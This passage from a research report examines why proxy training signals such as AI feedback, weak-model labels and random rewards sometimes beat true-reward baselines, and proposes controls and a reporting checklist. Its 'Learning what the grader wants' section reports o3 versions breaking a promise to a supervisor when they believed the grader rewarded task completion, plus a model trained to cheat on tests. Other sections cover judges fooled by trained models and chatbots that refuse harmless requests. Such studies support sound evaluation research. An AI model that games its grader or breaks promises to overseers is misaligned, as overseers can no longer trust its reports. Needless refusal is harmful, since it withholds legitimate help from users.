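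The form of the labels may have helped too. PaLM 2 L's labels were probabilities, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, while the human labels recorded only a choice. Lee and colleagues found that many responses in the harmlessness task were equally safe. If d is the difference between the reward model's scores for two responses, and q is the labelled probability that the first is better, training changes d in proportion to

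$$q-\text{sigmoid}(d)$$

For two equally safe responses with equal scores, d is 0 and the sigmoid is 0.5. A label of 0.5 leaves the scores unchanged, but a forced choice sets q to 0 or 1 and pushes them apart. These pushes tend to cancel over many pairs, but they add noise. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better than labels of 0 or 1 in their own training. Rounding PaLM 2 L's labels to 0 or 1 would show how much of the 12-point lead depended on using probabilities.

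### Cheap labels, and where they fail

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost about $0.06 per comparison at 2023 prices, less than a tenth as much as human labels. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback for tasks where human labels are scarce, expensive or inconsistent.

AI labellers can also be inconsistent. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smaller PaLM 2 XS did so in 56%. The researchers reduced this bias by asking the model about each pair in both orders and averaging the answers. Human labellers can't easily do this because they remember what they have just read.

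The quality of AI labels also depends on the task. According to *HRLAIF* (2024), basic AI feedback made a chatbot less helpful, mainly because the AI's labels were less accurate for some kinds of request, which left the reward model poor at judging whether responses were correct. The chatbot still won human comparisons more often after this training than before, so a rise in human preference can hide a loss of correctness.

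### A tiny model's labels

The AI labeller doesn't have to be large. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on part of Anthropic's human preference data and had it label the rest. They then trained larger models on these labels and, for comparison, identical models on the human labels for the same pairs.

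A separate "gold" reward model scored the results, as in Gao and colleagues' work. Models trained on OPT-125M's labels matched or beat those trained on human labels, across several model families and student sizes from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, each side won about half the time. The standard error with 100 prompts is about 5 percentage points, so the GPT-4 results show a match but don't confirm the lead in gold reward.

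OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Where they disagreed, the responses people chose had an average gold reward of 5.53, compared with 5.17 for OPT-125M's choices. The human choice scored at least as high in 55.7% of these pairs. Tao and Li argue that the human labels were similarly imperfect, because OPT-125M's choice scored higher in the other 44.3%. But the human labels were somewhat better by the study's own measure, so better labels can't explain why the models trained on OPT-125M's labels scored higher. Those labels may have been easier to learn, because a single small model produced them all.

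Another experiment suggests that the scores depended only partly on the labels. Tao and Li split OPT-125M's labels into those that matched the human labels and those that didn't, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each group.

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2.2 |
| All of OPT-125M's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only those that agreed | 100% | 4.78 |
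| Only those that disagreed | 0% | 4.01 |

Labels that contradicted the human labels every time still produced 69% of the full gain, probably because each student began by imitating the chosen responses. Even the worse response in a pair is usually a passable chatbot reply, so imitating it improves a model that has never trained as a chatbot. The disagreements also tended to involve responses of similar quality, where a wrong label does little damage.

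Tao and Li's result still depends partly on human judgement, since OPT-125M learned from human labels before producing its own. GPT-4, working from instructions alone, was sometimes a less effective labeller than OPT-125M.

### Judges that favour their own students

Researchers now often use a language model as the final judge too, which is a problem if it is related to the labeller. In Wen and colleagues' chatbot experiment, for example, both were based on Claude models, so the judge may have shared the labeller's preferences.

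Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of the same small model, each to imitate one set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another on two general chat benchmarks.

Let W_ij be the share of comparisons that student i wins when model j is the judge, where student i learned from model i. The preference leakage score is

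$$\frac12\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right],\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini's student 40%, while Gemini does the reverse. Each student gets 60% from its own teacher, which is 20% higher than its 50% average over the two judges, so the score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair had an average score of 23.6% for bias toward their own students. If that bias were symmetrical, each judge would pick its own student about 62% of the time when the two students were equally good. The GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost no bias, with a score of −0.1%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score also depended on how the student learned and how closely the judge was related to the student's teacher.

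| What the student learned from | Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | the teacher itself | 23.6% |
| The teacher's answers | a close relative of the teacher | 8.9% |
| The teacher's answers | an older relative | 2.8% |
| The teacher's preferences between answers | the teacher itself | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to AI feedback. A score of 5.2% means the favored model would win about 53% of comparisons with an equally good one, so this bias could turn a tie into a narrow lead but would not explain a large one. Li and colleagues did not test harmlessness, but the bias may be larger there than this average suggests, because it was stronger on subjective questions and criteria, such as fairness, than on mathematics.

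The judges did not seem to recognise their students, since they identified them at about chance level. They responded largely to style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic habits but keep the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### How refusing everything earns a perfect score

A chatbot that answers every request with "I can't help with that" gets a perfect score on a test that measures only harm, because it never produces a harmful response. Similarly, a robot that hardly moves can stay within a limit on safety violations.

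Suppose a gardening chatbot gets 100 dangerous requests, such as how to poison a neighbour's dog, and 100 harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill aphids. Chatbot A refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and 5 of the harmless ones. Chatbot B refuses all 200. If every answer to a dangerous request is harmful, 95% of A's responses are harmless (190/200) and 100% of B's are. A test that also counts needless refusals as errors gives A 92.5% (185/200) and B 50% (100/200).

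An earlier Anthropic chatbot often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues therefore rated helpfulness separately, and found that AI feedback made chatbots less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. They also wrote 217 difficult test comparisons, some of which rank an evasive reply below a harmless, helpful one.

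Despite these precautions, chatbots trained too long on AI feedback were overoptimised. They became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

The 88% in Lee and colleagues' experiment had no such safeguard. People rated each response only as harmless or harmful, without considering helpfulness, so more frequent refusals could account for some of the lead. But there is reason to doubt that they account for all of it, because the human labels came from the earlier Anthropic project, whose instructions had favoured evasive replies. One would therefore expect the chatbot trained on those labels to refuse more often than the one trained on AI feedback. Refusal rates on harmless requests would settle the question.

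### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) titled their paper "Safetywashing", their term for developers presenting such a gain as progress in safety.

To find out which tests are open to this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. They combined each model's 12 scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score, where a higher safety score always meant safer behaviour.

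| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral norms) | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81% |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 79% |
| Three tests of resistance to jailbreaks | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy (not just repeating the user's opinion) | −67% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study rose mostly with general capability. But more capable models tended to do slightly worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. A better score on these tests is therefore harder to attribute to general improvement, although it could still come from refusing more requests. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed since.

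The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. Ren and colleagues used two metrics to measure how well models' confidence matched their accuracy on the same questions. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also rewards correct answers. The other metric, which isolates errors in confidence, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

General ability probably doesn't explain Lee and colleagues' result, because both chatbots started from the same model. It is a more plausible explanation when a company compares a new chatbot trained on AI feedback with last year's chatbot trained on human labels. If the new one also has a stronger base model, a higher TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that the AI feedback helped.

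### Learning what the grader wants

Even a test that counts needless refusals can't show why a model behaves well. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

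If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

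$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader wants it})-\text{rate}(\text{grader opposes it})$$

where each rate is how often the model shows the behaviour. A large positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but needed that tool to finish its task.

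| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader wants task done | Broke promise, grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A test that signalled it was measuring honesty could therefore have ranked the late version as safer.

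The method also passed a check on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. In a coding-style test, that model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. However, the increase during o3's training was clear on some coding tasks but small or uncertain on others, and Højmark and colleagues claim it only for the kinds of task they tested. Safety training might also have changed the result.

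These findings weaken the prediction that Lee and colleagues' chatbot will behave the same way when it believes that nobody is grading it, or that the grader wants something else. They don't show that the chatbot was pleasing its grader, or that AI feedback encourages this more than human feedback does, since a model can learn to please either kind of grader. They also don't make a high harmlessness score false, because the responses people rated harmless may well have been harmless.

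## How to find out why a proxy won

Most studies in which a proxy matched or beat an oracle baseline leave out at least one run that could have shown why. For each main case, the table lists the best-fitting explanation and the missing run.

| Case | Proxy signal | Result against the oracle | Best-supported explanation | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | preferences and safety labels | matched BC-Safe on safety, fell behind TraC | strong full-label baselines left out | PreSa's own training with true rewards and costs |
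| Learned safety score in weighted cloning | comparisons by cost | lower cost on nine of nine tasks, lower return on eight | the training rule made poor use of exact costs | separate tuning of the rule for exact costs |
| RLSF | safety labels on segments | safer on some tasks, lower return on all ten | overcounted costs left a safety margin | the true cost with a stricter limit |
| ATAC on Hopper medium | zero, random or negated rewards | led by 3 to 6 points on equal data | longer recordings showed better behaviour | the true reward with less discounting |
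| OPPO | preferences | matched | a different algorithm | the true reward in OPPO's algorithm |
| Contrastive preference learning | preferences from an expert's values | beat cloning of high-reward episodes | the labels carried the expert's knowledge | an oracle with the same expert's values |
| Enduro | human preferences | beat it in a single run | people rewarded useful steps that the game did not | repeat runs with human labels |
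| High-variance reward models | learned rewards | ahead for about one pass, then behind | larger score differences sped up early training | the true reward at equal variance within prompts |
| Random rewards on MATH-500 | coin tosses | 7.7 points short | more reliable use of existing abilities | the best prompt before and after training |
| ICM on Alpaca | self-generated labels | beat human labels by 2.5 points | noisier labels in training than in testing | training on majority votes |
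| AI feedback on harmlessness | an AI's preferences | beat human labels, 88% to 76% | unsettled | refusal rates on harmless requests |

For PreSa, OPPO and contrastive preference learning, the proxy and the oracle baseline also used different algorithms.

Eight tests help distinguish the explanations. The easiest to run reuse trained agents, most of the others need extra training runs, and the hardest to run needs new data. Before running any of them, researchers should check that the proxy's lead is real.

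### Is the lead larger than chance?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much published scores depend on luck. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of those runs to see what scores a paper with only a few runs would have reported. They concluded that reliable median scores would take 50 to 100 runs per game, while most papers on this benchmark had used three or five.

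Few teams can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a single average. To calculate one, researchers draw runs at random from each task's results, allowing repeats, and average them. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. The method worked well with ten runs per task, but with three the intervals were too narrow.

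Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting how often one method beats another when one run of each is picked at random. Suppose a proxy-trained agent scores 65, 68 and 70 in three runs, and an oracle-trained agent scores 20, 72 and 78. The proxy-trained agent's average is 11 points higher, yet it wins only three of the nine possible pairings, all against the other agent's one bad run. When Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to the 16 Procgen games, several published improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method.

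Measuring how much a method's results vary takes more training runs, because extra test episodes only measure each trained policy more precisely. On Swimmer, where the learned filter in *Certified Safety Curation* failed even in longer tests, the 95% interval for its average cost over five training runs was 59 ± 62. That interval includes the limit of 20, so five new runs might have passed.

### An interval for seven safe tasks out of eight

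Counts of safe tasks need intervals too. Of the eight BulletGym tasks, for example, PreSa is safe on seven, BC-Safe on six and CDT on five.

We treat the eight tasks as a random sample of similar tasks and let p be the share of all such tasks on which PreSa would be safe. The lower end of an exact 95% interval for p is the value at which PreSa would be safe on seven or more of the eight tasks only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the value at which it would be safe on seven or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

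$$8p^7(1-p)+p^8=0.025\ \Rightarrow\ p\approx 0.47$$

$$1-p^8=0.025\ \Rightarrow\ p\approx 0.997$$

PreSa's interval therefore runs from 47% to almost 100%. The same calculation gives 35% to 97% for BC-Safe and 24% to 91% for CDT, so results on eight tasks are weak evidence about which method is safest.

Comparing the methods task by task uses the data better, because only tasks where one method is safe and the other isn't help to rank them. BulletGym has three such tasks, with PreSa safe on two and BC-Safe on one. If a fair coin decided each of the three, PreSa would win at least two of them half of the time.

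Of the 38 tasks, only PreSa is safe on 13 and only CDT is safe on three. Sixteen flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 2% of the time. The probability here is probably higher, because many of the tasks are variants of one another and not independent. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation for PreSa's lead, and the position of the pass mark is a better one.

Even if the proxy and the oracle are equally good, the proxy has a 99.8% chance of leading on at least one of nine datasets. Reporting only some of the datasets, chosen after seeing the results, can then make luck look like a trend. Authors can prevent this by reporting every dataset or by setting the selection rule before they see any scores.

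### Plot return against cost

A proxy may look safer only because it produces a more cautious policy. To check, researchers train or run each method at several cost limits and plot its return against its cost.

- If both methods lie on the same curve, the proxy was only more cautious, and a stricter limit would have made the oracle equally safe.
- If the proxy's curve is higher, it earns more at the same cost.
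- If the curves cross, the better method depends on the limit.

For CDT, this requires only a new target cost, without retraining. Gong and colleagues have already varied PreSa's safety target δ on two BulletGym tasks, but did not compare the results with the baselines.

| Method | BallRun return | BallRun cost | DroneCircle return | DroneCircle cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa, δ = 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.94 | 0.60 | 2.21 |
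| PreSa, δ = 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1.83 |
| PreSa, δ = 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.43 |
| PreSa, δ = 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 1.13 |
| PreSa, δ = 0.95 (published) | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| BC-Safe | 0.27 | 1.46 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| CDT | 0.39 | 1.16 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

On DroneCircle, CDT stays within the cost limit and gets a higher return than PreSa does at any setting. BC-Safe gets a higher return and a lower cost than PreSa does at its published setting.

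On BallRun, PreSa is the only one of the three that can meet the limit. But interpolating linearly between its two loosest settings gives a return of about 0.28 at CDT's cost of 1.16, where CDT earns 0.39. So caution doesn't fully explain PreSa's lower return on these two tasks. The plot can't show whether the rest of the gap comes from the labels or the algorithm.

### Score the same agents in another way

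For robots, researchers can score both agents on the exact quantity that the oracle agent was trained to maximise, such as the discounted return. If the oracle agent wins on that measure but loses on the published one, the two measures differ in a way that favours the proxy. If it loses on both, its training did not fully maximise that quantity.

For language models, researchers can rescore the saved responses with a judge unrelated to the model that produced the training labels. If the proxy's lead disappears, the original judge probably shared the labelling model's preferences.

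A lead that survives a check by a second AI judge is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI judges make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. In another study they cite, a model trained against a reasoning judge also learned to fool the separate judge that was meant to check the results. The best check is therefore still to have people rate at least a sample of the responses without knowing which model wrote each one.

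### Swap the signals

When the proxy method and the oracle baseline use different algorithms, the most direct test is to train each algorithm on each signal. Suppose a team's new algorithm scores 80 with preference labels, and an older algorithm scores 70 with the true reward. The team reports that preferences beat the true reward by 10 points. It then tests the other two combinations, training each of the four combinations five times.

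| | True reward | Preference labels | Effect of using labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older algorithm | 70 | 58 | −12 |
| New algorithm | 84 | 80 | −4 |
| Effect of the new algorithm | +14 | +22 | |

1. The average effect of the labels is (−12 − 4)/2 = −8 points.
2. The average effect of the new algorithm is (14 + 22)/2 = +18 points.
3. The interaction is −4 − (−12) = +8 points. In other words, the new algorithm loses 8 points less than the older one when labels replace the true reward.

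In the example, the published gap is the sum of the two average effects, 18 − 8 = 10. The new algorithm produced the win, and the labels made the result worse. The effects always add up this way when a comparison changes both the algorithm and the signal, so a good enough algorithm can hide a weaker signal.

If the new algorithm had scored 74 with the true reward, the labels would have raised its score by 6 points while lowering the older algorithm's by 12. That would have meant either that the labels suit the way the new algorithm learns or that one of its settings works well only with them. If the labels had improved both algorithms' scores, the case that they are a better signal would be much stronger, provided they contained no outside knowledge.

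The interaction is the hardest of the three numbers to measure precisely. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6, each cell's average over five runs has a standard error of 6/√5, or about 2.7 points. The average effects have the same standard error, but the interaction adds and subtracts the four cell averages without halving the result, so its standard error is twice as large, about 5.4. The team can be confident that the new algorithm helps and that the labels hurt, but the interaction of 8 could still be chance. Halving its standard error would take 20 runs per cell.

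The PreSa paper tests three of the four combinations of algorithm and signal: CDT with true signals, CDT with learned signals, and PreSa with its labels. It doesn't test PreSa's algorithm with the true signals. TraC, the most similar method, is safe on three more tasks with true labels, which suggests that weaker labels also make PreSa somewhat less safe.

A swap covers only the algorithms in the table, and some algorithms cannot accept both signals. BC-Safe, for example, does not use a reward.

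### Remove the information from the signal

The wrong-reward controls that Li and colleagues recommend should use the proxy's own algorithm. If it takes preferences directly, researchers can shuffle the labels instead. The following ratio then shows how much of the reward-dependent part of the score the proxy recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}-J_{\text{wrong}}}{J_{\text{oracle}}-J_{\text{wrong}}}$$

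J_wrong is the highest score from a wrong reward. On Hopper medium-replay, ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward, and its J_wrong was 77.2, from random rewards. A proxy that scored 90 there would have 89% of the oracle's score but would have recovered only 53% of the 24.3 points that depend on the reward. If the oracle barely beats the wrong rewards, you can't tell from that dataset whether the proxy works. The positive data bias estimate can identify many such datasets.

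Safety scores need a control that is cautious but uses no safety information. Haroon and Fleming cloned the lowest-return episodes, using as many as there were safe episodes in the data. The cloned policies were safe on eight of 15 tasks, compared with five for CDT with exact costs. A proxy that passed eight tasks might therefore have learned only to earn low returns. But the low-return policies were badly unsafe on four of the five speed-limit tasks, so it also matters which tasks a method passes.

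For language models, Gupta and Joshi recommend using random rewards and a reward for correct formatting alone as controls. If a model improves with either, much of the proxy's gain may be unrelated to the accuracy of its labels, though the controls don't show why the model improved.

### Give the oracle the proxy's format

A proxy and a true reward can differ in format as well as in accuracy. Researchers can add up the true signal over segments, reduce it to yes/no labels, or smooth it over time, and then retrain the oracle on the result.

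Suppose a robot's exact costs over four steps are 0, 0, 0 and 1, where the 1 marks a collision. To smooth them, a researcher could assign half of each cost to the step where it occurs, 30% to the step before and 20% to the step before that. The costs become 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The total is still 1, but the signal now starts rising two steps before the collision.

If the smoothed oracle matches the proxy, the proxy led because it gave early warning, which the exact cost could also have provided. If the oracle still loses, something else explains the lead, perhaps how the proxy treats similar states. *Certified Safety Curation* included one such conversion, to exact future costs, among its oracle controls.

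Converting a signal can also make it worse. Gong and colleagues retrained the cost model in Safe-RLHF (CDT) on yes/no labels only. On DroneCircle the cost rose from 0.87 to 1.19, over the limit, while on BallRun it fell slightly, from 1.65 to 1.52. Each conversion also adds settings, such as the smoothing weights, and choosing them poorly can make the oracle look worse than it is.

### Train for longer

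A proxy may win only because training stopped early. To check this, researchers can continue both runs, save copies of the models along the way, and record the true reward alongside the reward used for training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend.

If the oracle overtakes the proxy later in training, the proxy only made learning faster. If the proxy's true score falls while its training reward keeps rising, the agent is overoptimising the proxy. If the proxy's lead lasts until both scores level off, that points to a problem with the oracle's training that more time won't fix.

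Short runs can miss these changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task on which the checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge after about 250 steps, or near step 450 when the checker was a language model.

Researchers also have to choose the final score the same way for both agents. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published result for CURL, an Atari algorithm, was its best score during training, while most papers reported the score at the end. CURL had appeared better than DER, an older algorithm, but DER was better when both were scored the same way.

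### Tune both agents with the same budget

Tuning one method more than the other can give it a lead even if the two are equally good. Suppose measured scores vary by chance between settings with a standard deviation of 4 points. A team that tries ten settings for its proxy and reports the best can expect a score about 6 points above the average. If it runs the oracle only once, it can expect the proxy to appear about 6 points better.

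*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) argues that many papers tune their agents by testing them in the simulator and do not say how often, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. It defines a method as an algorithm plus a range for each setting that stays the same across datasets, and it counts every test episode used for tuning.

1. They train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the range and record each policy's score over many episodes.
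2. They simulate a user who has eight of these policies and can test one of them per episode. A standard rule chooses which to test next.
3. After each episode, they note the true average score of the policy that looks best so far.
4. They repeat the simulation 500 times, which gives a curve of performance against the number of test episodes.

None of the ten algorithms tested with this procedure was consistently best across the nine datasets. More testing sometimes led to a worse choice, because some policies with a mediocre average occasionally score very well and look best after an episode or two. Earlier, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) found in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* that the ranking of two algorithms reversed once users could test eight or more policies.

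The same curves could compare a proxy with an oracle. If the oracle starts behind but catches up after 50 test episodes, its default settings were poor. If it stays behind, tuning within that range doesn't explain the proxy's win. The proxy's curve also shows how much it depends on tuning with the true score.

Equal tuning doesn't make a dataset informative. ATAC scored higher with zero rewards than with the true rewards on Hopper medium, one of the nine datasets that Jackson and colleagues recommend.

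### Collect data without the suspected bias

Repeating the comparison on new data takes the most work. If researchers suspect that the length of the recordings reveals which behaviour is good, they can let every new recording run for the same number of steps, even after a fall. If they suspect that a language model has memorised the test, they can write new questions. If the proxy's lead disappears, it probably depended on the old data, but the new data may also be harder or different in some other way, so it helps to change one property at a time.

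The team should keep all settings fixed, or it may tune its method to the new data as well. Haroon and Fleming held back five BulletGym tasks until they had fixed every setting, and their filter stayed within the cost limit on all five. They also wrote down some of their predictions before the relevant runs and reported the results whether or not the predictions held.

Language-model results need to be tested on other models as well as on new questions. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, which responds unusually to random rewards.

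### A reporting checklist

Authors can use this list before claiming that a proxy matched or beat the true signal, and reviewers can use it to check the claim. Some items come from published recommendations or practice, and the rest are this report's own proposals.

| What to report | Origin |
|---|---|
| Results for each algorithm with each signal, or the reason a combination is impossible | proposed here |
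| The range of settings and the number of test episodes used to tune each method | Jackson and colleagues |
| Scores with zero, random and negated rewards | Li and colleagues |
| For language models, scores with random and format-only rewards, on several model families and on questions newer than the models | Gupta and Joshi |
| For safety scores, the result of a low-return control | proposed here, after a control in *Certified Safety Curation* |
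| Intervals for overall scores, and the score of every run | Agarwal and colleagues |
| For counts of safe tasks, the number on which only one of the two methods is safe | proposed here |
| Every task, or a rule for choosing tasks that predates the results | proposed here |
| Return and cost at several cost limits | proposed here |
| The true reward throughout training, with both the final and the best score | Gupta and Joshi |
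| The identity of the final judge | Gupta and Joshi |
| Any relation between the judge and the source of the training labels | proposed here |
| Predictions written down before the runs | practice in *Certified Safety Curation* |
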